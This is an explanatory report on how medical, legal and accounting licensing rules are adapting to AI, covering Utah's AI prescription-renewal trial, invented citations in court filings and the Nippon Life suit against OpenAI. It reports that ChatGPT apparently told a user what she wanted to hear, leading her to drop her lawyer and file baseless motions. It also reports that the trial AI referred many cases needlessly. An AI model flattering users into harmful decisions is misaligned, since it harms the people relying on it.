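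The workgroup includes representatives of state boards, outside experts and other interested parties. In July 2026 eleven advocacy organizations urged the federation to get state boards to oppose AI prescription renewals, the subject of Utah's trial, until their legality and safety had been reviewed, according to Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026).

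Only 24 of 63 medical and osteopathic boards had put AI on the agenda since 2023, according to a review of their minutes reported by Sherman, and most of those 24 were still learning about the subject. The workgroup's draft was expected in December 2026 but was not public by December 5. The federation's delegates are due to receive the final report in April 2027, about fifteen months after Utah began its trial.

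## The Utah trial of AI prescription renewals

A 2024 law, Senate Bill 149, let Utah start its trial without its medical board. The law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce and required it to run a regulatory sandbox for companies in any industry. A company submits a plan for deployment and safety, and the state reports what it learns to the legislature. Zach Boyd, the office's director, said the program serves products that lack a "good regulatory pathway" under Utah law, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

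The state and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025. The system went live in December (Deseret News, 2026), and the state announced it on January 6. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the medical board's members learned of the system from the news. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing and allows one extension of up to 12 more, so the trial needed that extension to continue past October 2026.

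### What the system may do

A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic's system compares the photo with records from Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent changes in health and overdue laboratory tests. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system can send the patient's pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, with a note telling the pharmacist that it came from an AI.

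The system may renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed and that are on a list of about 190. The list includes antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. The system may not start or change a treatment, or renew a controlled substance. It must refer a case to a physician if the case is complex, if the information conflicts, or if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

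The ban on changing treatment prevents the AI from choosing a bad new dose, but staying on the old dose can also harm a patient. Someone whose kidneys are failing may need less of a drug they have taken safely for years. The system can protect that patient only if it recognizes the problem and refers the case.

### Three phases without a pass mark

In phase one, which originally covered 250 patients, physicians approve each renewal in advance. In phase two, they review each one soon after the system issues it. In phase three, they check a monthly sample of renewals, analyze the referred cases every quarter, and review the whole system once a year. A second AI model screens every conversation for errors.

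Fierce Healthcare described phase two as checking only 10 percent of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the full review in the agreement. Boyd can give written approval for changes to the company's plan after consulting the licensing division.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no minimum scores. In phase one, the company must track how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. The state told the board that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it advances, which leaves officials to decide what counts as passing after they see the results. Phase one was still running around August 2026, seven months after the announcement.

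### The board's objections and the state's answers

Boyd attended the medical board's March meeting, where several members said the trial amounted to practicing medicine without a license. The chair, Alan Smith, feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths," according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. Eleven of the 14 members then signed the board's April 20 letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Boyd and Mark Steinagel, who heads the licensing division, replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

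| Issue | The board, April 20 | The state, April 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The board heard of the trial only after it had started | Several medical professionals reviewed the plan, and the state adopted many of their changes |
| Reassessment | Every renewal needs a clinical decision on dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works | The AI asks about these matters, and a physician checks every renewal in phase one |
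| Financial motives | They overrode the duty to protect patients | The state has no interest in any company's financial results |
| The board's role | People with medical backgrounds must review all proposals in advance | The board is advisory, and is welcome to review data and future proposals |
| Suspension | Immediately, pending discussion | No, because physicians still review every decision |

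The department told KUER that state law didn't require it to consult the board. Boyd and Steinagel also objected that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting. Their reply didn't give the outside reviewers' overall conclusions, so the board couldn't tell whether those reviewers had endorsed the trial or only suggested improvements. Doctronic seems to have expected the board to take an interest. In its proposal, the company promised to share performance results with the board and described the trial as a chance for the board to learn and write suitable policies.

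The dispute over reassessment is partly about what to compare the AI with. The board described how a careful physician renews a prescription, but in practice a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days without asking the prescriber. The state's office made this comparison two weeks later in a memorandum on patient records. It is a fair reply to the claim that every renewal now gets a fresh clinical assessment, but it doesn't show that the AI's assessment is good.

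Boyd also told the board that physicians couldn't opt out, because patients decide whether to use the service. Some doctors limit refills so that patients come in for a blood test. They can't stop those patients from going to Doctronic instead, and would have to rely on the system to detect the overdue test.

The state's answer about financial motives covered only its own. Doctronic's renewals are currently free in Utah, but the company charges $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*. The company has also talked to regulators in Arizona and hopes to add more drugs, so it would benefit from good results in Utah. Physicians also have a financial interest, because patients who can renew online may not pay for an office visit.

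The refusal to suspend the trial was based on phase one's safeguards. These address the board's worry about patients being harmed in April, but not its objection to the later phases, which will not have them.

The board could only advise, but its public objection had some effect. By August, Boyd had formed a joint working group with the board. In a slide deck, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, Boyd asked its members to help judge the trial's results and about 40 new proposals. The slides also list an advisory group of clinicians, researchers and others, including a partner at an investment firm.

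### Whether the AI should see patients' records

Surescripts can show that a patient collected a blood pressure drug in March, but not that the patient's blood pressure has since fallen too low. A full medical record may contain that, along with test results, new diagnoses and a specialist's note to stop the drug. On May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered three options:

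- require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record, or hold a free video visit, before renewing anything
- require it to recommend one of these, and to record the reason if the patient declines
- leave the rules as they were

The office recommended the second. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out some of the people the trial is meant to help, since about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A free video visit would have let many of them take part, though some would have declined it. The office also argued that emergency departments, telehealth companies and pharmacists often work without full records.

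The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is weak, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them. It adds that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's system does.

The office considered the risk modest mainly because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. The memorandum itself identifies thyroid tests, and kidney tests for people on metformin, as useful parts of a full record. The office also pointed to physicians' review of every renewal in phase one, but that review ends with phase one, while the rule on records would presumably continue.

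Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and the office largely agreed with them on these drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it wanted the system to ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal and refer anyone who reported one. These patients would also need current lab results on file and a physician visit at about 90 days. The office proposed similar visits for people on long-term prednisone, a steroid, and chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

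It also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service. The agreement with the state preserved patients' right to sue, but the company's terms said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. According to Boyd's slides, the changes to the trial included removing one drug, strengthening the requirements on records and adding terms to clarify liability. These changes came even though the medical professionals who reviewed the plan before launch had already removed several risky drugs, which suggests that consulting the board earlier would have been useful.

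### What the first results show

Before the trial, the main evidence for Doctronic's system was the company's own study of 500 urgent-care visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2 percent. But a patient with a new complaint, such as a sore throat, presents a different problem from one who has taken a medication for years, such as a blood thinner. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, found meaningful guardrails in the agreement but limited evidence from before the launch. The state has since listed Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, as a member of its advisory group.

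In May, the state published results from the trial's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal 97 percent of the time. The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician. The physician considered 69 percent of these referrals appropriate and 31 percent too cautious, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

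Fierce Healthcare reported these percentages but not the number of renewals they were based on, and it called the sample small. The table applies the percentages to 1,000 requests for illustration.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither physician agrees | 22 |
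| AI refers the case, physician considers this appropriate | 193 |
| AI refers the case, physician considers this too cautious | 87 |

The 97 percent figure is biased in the system's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second opinion could only raise the AI's score. If second physicians had also checked the 655 renewals that the first had accepted, they would probably have questioned some of them. When the first physician hesitated, the second agreed with the AI about two times in three, so physicians' opinions are a rough standard for judging it. Boyd's slides describe this more favorably, as reviewers agreeing with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

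Agreement also doesn't show whether the AI failed to ask something important, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the AI didn't discover it, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal and count as agreeing. The American College of Physicians argued in its June 25 letter to the board that agreement rates alone don't establish that a system is safe to use independently. It wanted evaluators to look for clinically significant problems that the AI had missed.

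The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company has an interest in the outcome. The state has started an independent evaluation. Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that the company's data collection appeared flawed and that the state should suspend and redesign the trial.

About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company had rated the risk in the disagreements it analyzed as minor to moderate at worst. These findings are reassuring about the AI and physicians working together, but much less so about the AI alone, because the physicians could stop its bad renewals before anyone took the pills. A dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would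 probably not appear in the first 250. Doctronic also has to report only the harms it becomes aware of, so the data may omit a patient hospitalized with internal bleeding.

At that point, the state also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Patients and pharmacists had mentioned round-the-clock service and help in several languages. The state did not yet know whether the trial was achieving its main purpose of getting people to take their medicines more reliably.

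The system that reaches phase three may also differ from the one measured in phase one. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests where physicians had found its referrals too cautious. Eliminating all those referrals would reduce physicians' caseload from 280 to 193 per 1,000 requests, but might also cause the system to approve requests that need a physician. Patients' behavior may change too, as regular users could learn which answers lead to a referral. An outside security test found weaknesses when people deliberately tried to mislead the system.

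### The opposition and the state's next trials

The internists' college left open the possibility of unsupervised renewals. It urged the board to oppose them until independent evidence showed they were safe, effective and fair, with appropriate physician oversight still in place. But it didn't say what error rate would be acceptable, so its members and the state could disagree about whether the same results met its standard.

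Public Citizen (2026) and ten other groups took a harder position in their July 30 letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards. They want a licensed clinician to meaningfully review each patient's circumstances before a renewal, which would rule out phase three however well the AI performed. They also want boards to require records of when clinicians override the AI, since a physician under pressure to work fast may approve everything. They argue that technology offices should defer to licensing boards on medical practice and patient safety, which in Utah would have given the medical board the decision. Some of the signatories represent health workers, including the AFT and the National Association of Social Workers, but the records they want would expose careless reviews by physicians as well as errors by the AI.

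Utah has meanwhile expanded its program. According to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026), it approved a trial of psychiatric renewals by another company, Legion, and in early October added three more trials that could eventually provide care without human review. In one of them, Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments, which Doctronic's system may not do. Physicians approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 500 daily after the AI has issued them, and then check a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The first stage is smaller than Doctronic's, even though choosing a treatment is harder than renewing one. However, errors in prescribing acne cream are less dangerous than errors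 in prescribing blood thinners. Nolla says it worked with the medical board before the launch.

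## Law: duties to check AI and bans on unlicensed advice

People may represent themselves in court and write their filings with any software they like. An AI system can therefore draft a lawsuit without a state waiving its rules, as Utah had to do before an AI system could renew prescriptions. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two recent studies found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers.

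The legal profession's rules affect both lawyers and non-lawyers who use AI for legal work. Lawyers may use AI but must check what it produces. People and companies without a license may not practice law for others, and courts have yet to settle whether a company breaks that ban when its chatbot gives legal advice. In most states, the highest court has final authority over both sets of rules, and some of these courts leave daily administration to the state bar.

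### What lawyers must check

The best-known guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) published in July 2024. The ABA is a professional association and can't discipline anyone, but state supreme courts base their binding rules of conduct on its model rules. The opinion applies existing duties to generative AI (GAI). Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, keep clients' secrets out of tools that might reveal them, and supervise how their staff use AI. How much checking they must do depends "on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

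Under the opinion, lawyers should review the AI's analysis and citations before filing anything in court. But a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all, as long as the lawyer has tested the tool on some of them and found the summaries accurate. Texas, by contrast, requires health-care practitioners to review every record that AI helped to create.

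The opinion also limits what lawyers can charge for work done with AI. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes producing a draft with an AI tool may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Hourly lawyers are therefore paid for careful checking, while lawyers on a fixed fee have an incentive to check less because the extra time reduces their profit.

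Ethics bodies in North Carolina (2024), Texas and Oregon (both 2025) have since reached similar conclusions. For court filings, judges could already apply Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and a judge can punish a lawyer who didn't.

### The lawyers who signed without checking

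Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and page numbers. Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a database of court and tribunal decisions that deal with such inventions. A case is normally included only if the court found, or at least strongly implied, that someone relied on made-up material; an opponent's accusation isn't enough. The database had 2,334 cases from around the world by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

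Lawyers were responsible for about two in five of the US cases. When Vaquill counted on October 12, 587 of the 1,492 US cases involved a lawyer and 885 involved people representing themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found about the same split in June. The number of US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by the October count.

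The number of new cases may have peaked. Robert reported 462 cases across all countries and kinds of litigant in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. The recent figures will probably rise, though, because Charlotin is still finding older decisions. The total grew by about 150 between October 10 and late November, but only 117 cases had been logged for the fourth quarter by then, so some of the added cases came from earlier quarters.

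Charlotin doesn't consider invented citations a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI, so the database can't show what share of them go wrong. It does show that hundreds of licensed people signed work without checking that the court decisions it cited exist. That check takes a minute or two, and the signers knew, or should have known, that a judge could punish them for skipping it. If some lawyers skip it, a signature is weak evidence that the signer did a harder check, such as reading a real decision to see whether it supports the argument. The database includes many filings that misdescribed real decisions, an error that better models may not remove as quickly as invented citations.

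Judges impose most of the penalties themselves, without waiting for the state bar. In Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers carried a financial penalty or fee award, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction. Some penalties are much heavier than a fine:

- In April 2026 a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a case without pay and referred the lawyer to the bar. The errors came from CoCounsel, an AI tool that a leading legal publisher sells to lawyers.
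- In June another federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It wrote that an early admission might have earned them less.
- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case included police testimony invented by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.
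- A New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

If a judge ends a case to punish a lawyer for not checking AI output, the client can lose as a result. These errors came to light because the opponent in a lawsuit has a reason to look for them and the judge reads both sides' filings. A will or a lease gets neither kind of scrutiny, and an error in one can go unnoticed for decades. The database therefore covers the part of legal work where someone is most likely to notice that a lawyer signed a document without checking it.

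### What counts as practicing law

Americans did not always need a license to do legal work. Kalish reports that an 1842 New Hampshire law let any citizen over 21 practice, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave every voter the same right. Other states were stricter. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it, saying the licensing law protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, corporations began to do legal work outside the courtroom, competing with lawyers for business. In the early twentieth century, bar associations pushed for wider bans on unlicensed legal work, also citing protection of the public.

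States still don't agree on what the bans cover. Most treat giving legal advice as practicing law but let anyone provide legal information, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025). Information is general, such as how long tenants have to answer an eviction notice, while advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends what to do. A search engine mostly provides information, but a chatbot gives advice as soon as it responds to a user who describes a problem and asks for help.

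Georgia forbids anyone but a lawyer to give legal advice, and its ban explicitly covers corporations as well as people. California's statute doesn't define the practice of law, leaving the definition to case law. Alaska's ban applies only to people who present themselves as attorneys, so a chatbot there could probably give legal advice as long as it didn't claim to be an attorney.

The bans' enforcers vary by state and include the attorney general, local prosecutors, the state bar and committees appointed by the state supreme court. Individual lawyers, bar associations and sometimes clients can sue too. Penalties can be severe; New York treats some unauthorized practice as a felony, with up to four years in prison. But enforcement is rare and irregular, so a company can't easily predict whether anyone will object to its product.

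Deborah Rhode and Lucy Buford Ricca surveyed enforcement officials and reviewed court decisions for *Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (2014), which examined who objects to unlicensed legal advice. Many complaints came from lawyers rather than clients. Most of the officials couldn't recall a case of serious harm to the public in the previous year. This fits the view that the bans protect incumbents, because officials concerned mainly with injured clients would presumably know of some.

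This finding has limits because officials learn only of harm that someone reports. Mistakes in a badly written will come to light only after the person who bought it has died, and immigrants cheated by fake lawyers may be afraid to contact any authority. Enforcement may also have deterred some of the people who would have done the most damage. Still, a state that wanted to protect clients would need to look for those who had been harmed, because a system that depends on lawyers' complaints will mostly find people who compete with lawyers.

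### Quicken Family Lawyer

A court first applied one of these bans to popular consumer software in the 1990s. Quicken Family Lawyer, published by Parsons Technology, offered more than 100 legal forms, including leases, premarital agreements and wills. The program asked users questions and added or removed clauses based on their answers. The Texas Supreme Court's committee on unauthorized practice, which had six lawyers and three members of the public, sued Parsons.

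In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas ruled for the committee and barred sales of the program in Texas. A book of blank forms with instructions would have been legal, but the judge decided that the program went further by tailoring the document to the user. The committee didn't have to prove that a bad form had hurt anyone.

The ban lasted only months. The Texas legislature changed the definition of practicing law, and an appeals court then set aside the judge's order. The new text exempts books, forms, software and similar products if they clearly state that they "are not a substitute for the advice of an attorney". The National Center for State Courts notes that this wording is not limited to programs that fill in forms. A chatbot company could therefore display the sentence and argue that the exemption covers its product. The exemption has no test of quality, so it would then protect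 the chatbot regardless of how good its advice was.

North Carolina reached a stricter compromise. Its state bar pursued LegalZoom, an online document company, which responded with an antitrust suit. They settled in 2015, the same year the Supreme Court ruled against the state's dental board, and the legislature later wrote the terms into law. A lawyer licensed in the state must review every blank template but not each customer's document, which spreads the cost of one review over thousands of documents. The company must also register with the bar, which can't refuse, and it may not disclaim liability to customers. The review rule works poorly for a language model, which writes each document from scratch and has no template for the lawyer to approve.

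### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

A federal court in Chicago now faces the question once raised about Quicken, whether software can practice law without a license. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI on March 4 over advice that ChatGPT gave to Graciela Dela Torre, who had once claimed disability benefits from the insurer.

According to Nippon, Dela Torre settled her claim in January 2024, took the payment and gave up the right to sue over the claim again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her that she couldn't. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslit". The answer was yes, so she fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. According to Kalish, Nippon alleges that she then made more than 60 filings, one of them with an invented citation.

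Nippon wants about $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages, according to the Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the courts and practicing law without a license. Illinois courts have defined the practice of law to include drafting court papers and, in general, "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Nippon also mentions in its complaint that OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to forbid the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice.

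OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts text, so it can't have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. It added that ChatGPT is helpful and improves access to justice. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. The case was still pending on October 9, when Kalish wrote about it.

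OpenAI's main argument and the Washington medical commission's draft policy both start from the premise that only humans can be licensed professionals. OpenAI infers that a ban on unlicensed practice therefore doesn't apply to its product. If the judge agrees, an AI company in Illinois could give advice that an unlicensed person would be penalized for giving. If the judge disagrees, almost any chatbot that answers a personal legal question could break the law, even if the answer is correct, because Illinois defines the practice of law so broadly.

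The judge may avoid choosing. Kalish notes that Nippon sued under a law written for unlicensed individuals, although a separate Illinois law has banned corporations from practicing law since 1917. The judge could also decide that a litigant has no right to sue over advice given to the other side.

The plaintiff here is the opponent of the person who got the advice, which fits Rhode and Ricca's finding that clients seldom start these disputes. But the allegations also illustrate harm to a client, since Dela Torre replaced a licensed lawyer who had already given her the right answer for free with a chatbot that told her what she wanted to hear.

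### New York's bill on professional chatbots

New York's Senate Bill 7263 would settle by statute a question that the Chicago court has to decide under older laws. The bill would make companies liable when their chatbots give a "substantive" response that would amount to unlicensed practice if it came from a human. It covers law, medicine and many other professions. People harmed by the advice could sue for their actual losses, and recover legal fees if the violation was willful. The company would have to disclose that the user is talking to AI, but Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that a disclaimer would not protect the company from liability. A firm that only licenses its model to the company running the chatbot would not be liable.

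The bill's title refers to chatbots "impersonating" professionals, but its stated purpose is the wider one of ensuring that "professional advice is provided only by human professionals", according to JD Supra's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. A Bloomberg Government article, *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), argues that the bill goes far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, expects the bill to lead to frivolous lawsuits and chatbots that refuse to give even basic information, according to Clark's *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (2026).

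The AI committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill but objected to its breadth. Its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), which doesn't represent the views of the whole association, warned that covering fields as different as optometry, land surveying and interior design could make the law hard to enforce and discourage legitimate uses of AI. The committee suggested starting with the professions where bad advice most directly threatens health, safety or constitutional rights. If it had only wanted to protect lawyers' income, it would have had no reason to object to covering interior designers, though the professions it would start with probably still include law.

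A right to sue for actual losses targets harm more directly than a ban does. A company whose chatbot was nearly always right would owe little in damages, while a criminal ban applies to good and bad advice alike. But the company would still have to defend itself whenever a user lost a case and blamed the chatbot, and it might stop the chatbot from answering legal questions to avoid those lawsuits. Users would then lose access to correct answers and have no one to sue for that loss.

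The bill reached the Senate floor calendar in March 2026, and its sponsors amended it on May 26. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), lists the covered professions by the articles of law that govern them and still includes optometrists, engineers and architects. The bill went back to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). Legislators had adjourned by the end of that week without either chamber passing it. New York's two-year session ends in December, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January.

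### People who have no lawyer

The strongest argument against all these restrictions is that most Americans with a legal problem have no lawyer. In three-quarters of civil cases in state courts, at least one side has no lawyer. Two-thirds of the population had a legal problem over a four-year period, and people resolved only about half of those problems. In some courts, as many as 95 percent of debt collection cases end in a default judgment, meaning the person sued never responded and automatically lost.

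Lawyers working for free can't close this gap. The average American lawyer donates about 30 hours a year, but lawyers would each have to donate more than 900 to give every household with a legal need even some help (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026, *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*). Over 100 million people earn too much for legal aid but too little to hire a lawyer.

Defenders of the bans reply that bad legal advice can be worse than none, because courts often don't give second chances. A person who misses a deadline to sue or signs a release can permanently lose a valid claim. In a single week in April 2026, according to Charlotin's database, a California federal court permanently dismissed a self-represented litigant's claim against a bank, and an Oregon appeals court threw out another's challenge to a state agency because the filing contained invented cases. By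 March, judges had ordered at least 24 self-represented Americans to pay money after they litigated with AI, one of them more than $66,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Charlotin cautioned that many of these people were also abusing the courts in other ways, so AI may not be the main reason they were punished.

Which side is right depends on what people would have done without the AI. Suppose 1,000 people have a good defense to a debt claim. Without AI, 900 of them would never respond and would lose, and 100 would hire a lawyer and win. If all 1,000 instead relied on a tool that guides 80 percent of its users to a successful defense, 720 of the 900 would win, but 20 of the 100 would lose. These numbers are invented, but they show how a tool can do far more good than harm while some people still lose rights that a lawyer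 would have protected. Dela Torre is like the 100 because she already had a lawyer. A tool that sent such people back to their lawyers would avoid much of the harm.

The bans may also deter the products with better safeguards. Bednarz and colleagues distinguish chatbots built for general use from tools built for one legal task, which often have a narrow scope, a lawyer's guidance and a way to hand difficult cases to a human. A small nonprofit may abandon a tool for tenants after one threatening letter, while OpenAI can afford to fight in court as people keep asking ChatGPT about their evictions.

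### Four ways to loosen the ban

The National Center for State Courts sets out three reforms, which a state could combine. Bednarz and colleagues, from Duke University's law school and IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, add a fourth that needs no change in the law.

| Reform | What changes | What protects the client | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit vetted tools | The ban exempts AI tools that meet set conditions | Rules on disclosure, data security and transparency | Somebody has to do the vetting, and repeat it when the model changes |
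| Regulatory sandbox | Approved companies may give advice during a monitored trial | Vetting before launch and reports of harm afterwards | Only the approved companies benefit |
| Narrower ban | Only people who pose as lawyers break it; work in court stays reserved | Clients know they aren't dealing with a lawyer | Nobody checks the quality of the advice |
| Non-prosecution policy | The regulator announces which tools it won't pursue | Conditions that the regulator chooses | Others can still sue, and the regulator can change its mind |

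Colorado tried the fourth approach in September 2025. The state supreme court's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which handles complaints about unauthorized practice, became the first American regulator to adopt a general policy of not prosecuting certain conduct by nonlawyers, including some uses of AI. A regulator can adopt such a policy in weeks or months, while a rule change can take years, and can revise it as AI improves. But the policy doesn't change the law. It doesn't bind other enforcement bodies or the regulator's successors, and a company can't use it as a defense in a civil suit, so a suit like Nippon's could still go ahead. For these reasons, Bednarz and colleagues call such policies a bridge to more lasting reform.

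Utah created a sandbox for legal services in 2020, more than five years before its trial of AI prescriptions. Companies with court approval may give legal advice directly to the public, including through software, and must report data on harm to their clients. The state supreme court, which licenses lawyers, started the program itself, so there was no dispute like the one over Doctronic.

The courts' center urges other states to act quickly, warning that control may pass to "less specialized governmental bodies" if supreme courts and state bars don't modernize the bans. That could be bad for clients, because legislators know less about legal practice. The courts and bars would also lose their authority over the market for legal help, so they have their own reasons to prefer a reform that they administer.

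### Garfield, an AI law firm in England

Japan is also reconsidering which work to reserve for license holders. In November, a government panel began discussing how much of that work AI may do, and the government plans to settle its basic approach by the end of the year, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026).

England bans much less unlicensed legal work than most American states do. Anyone there may give legal advice for money, so a company needs no license to offer an advice chatbot. It needs one only for certain activities reserved by law, such as conducting lawsuits for clients.

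In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the licensing body for solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, from the first reminder letter to the trial. The regulator had asked how the firm would check quality, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It announced the authorization on this basis:

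- The system takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- The system may not propose case law, because the risk of invented decisions is too high.
- Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces.
- The firm carries the same kind of insurance as other law firms.

Each step requires the client's approval, but clients are usually the people least able to spot a legal mistake. The solicitors are accountable for the output, but the conditions don't require them to read all of it. Philip Young, one of Garfield's founders, planned to check every output at first and move to sampling later. Garfield's prices would make it hard to keep checking every output. It charges as little as £2 for a reminder letter, which would pay for two minutes of review at £60 an hour.

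The rule against proposing case law prevents Garfield from citing invented cases, a mistake that has embarrassed many American lawyers. The regulator barred the function instead of relying on a solicitor to catch the errors. Garfield can work without case law because a claim for an unpaid invoice usually depends on the contract and the payment record. A firm that wanted to use AI for appeals would need another safeguard.

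## Accountancy: who may sign an audit that AI helped to do

Anyone in the United States may keep a company's books, with or without AI. State accountancy laws reserve much less work for license holders than the laws on medicine and legal practice do. Accountancy laws mainly reserve the attest service, an accountant's formal opinion on whether others can rely on information such as a company's accounts.

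### What the license covers

Most states broadly follow a model law, the *Uniform Accountancy Act* (2025). The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional association for certified public accountants (CPAs), publishes it with the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA), which represents the boards that license CPAs. The table shows the limits under the model law and federal tax law.

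| Work | Who may do it | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping books, or preparing financial statements without an accountant's report | Anyone | Nobody has to |
| Preparing a tax return | Anyone | The taxpayer, and any paid preparer |
| Compiling a client's figures into statements under the profession's standards, without vouching for them | A CPA | The CPA |
| Reviewing or auditing financial statements | CPAs working through a qualifying firm | A CPA, for the firm |

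The drafters justify the line between bookkeeping and auditing by who relies on the work. A shop owner who hires a bad bookkeeper bears most of the loss, but a bad audit can mislead lenders and investors who never chose the auditor.

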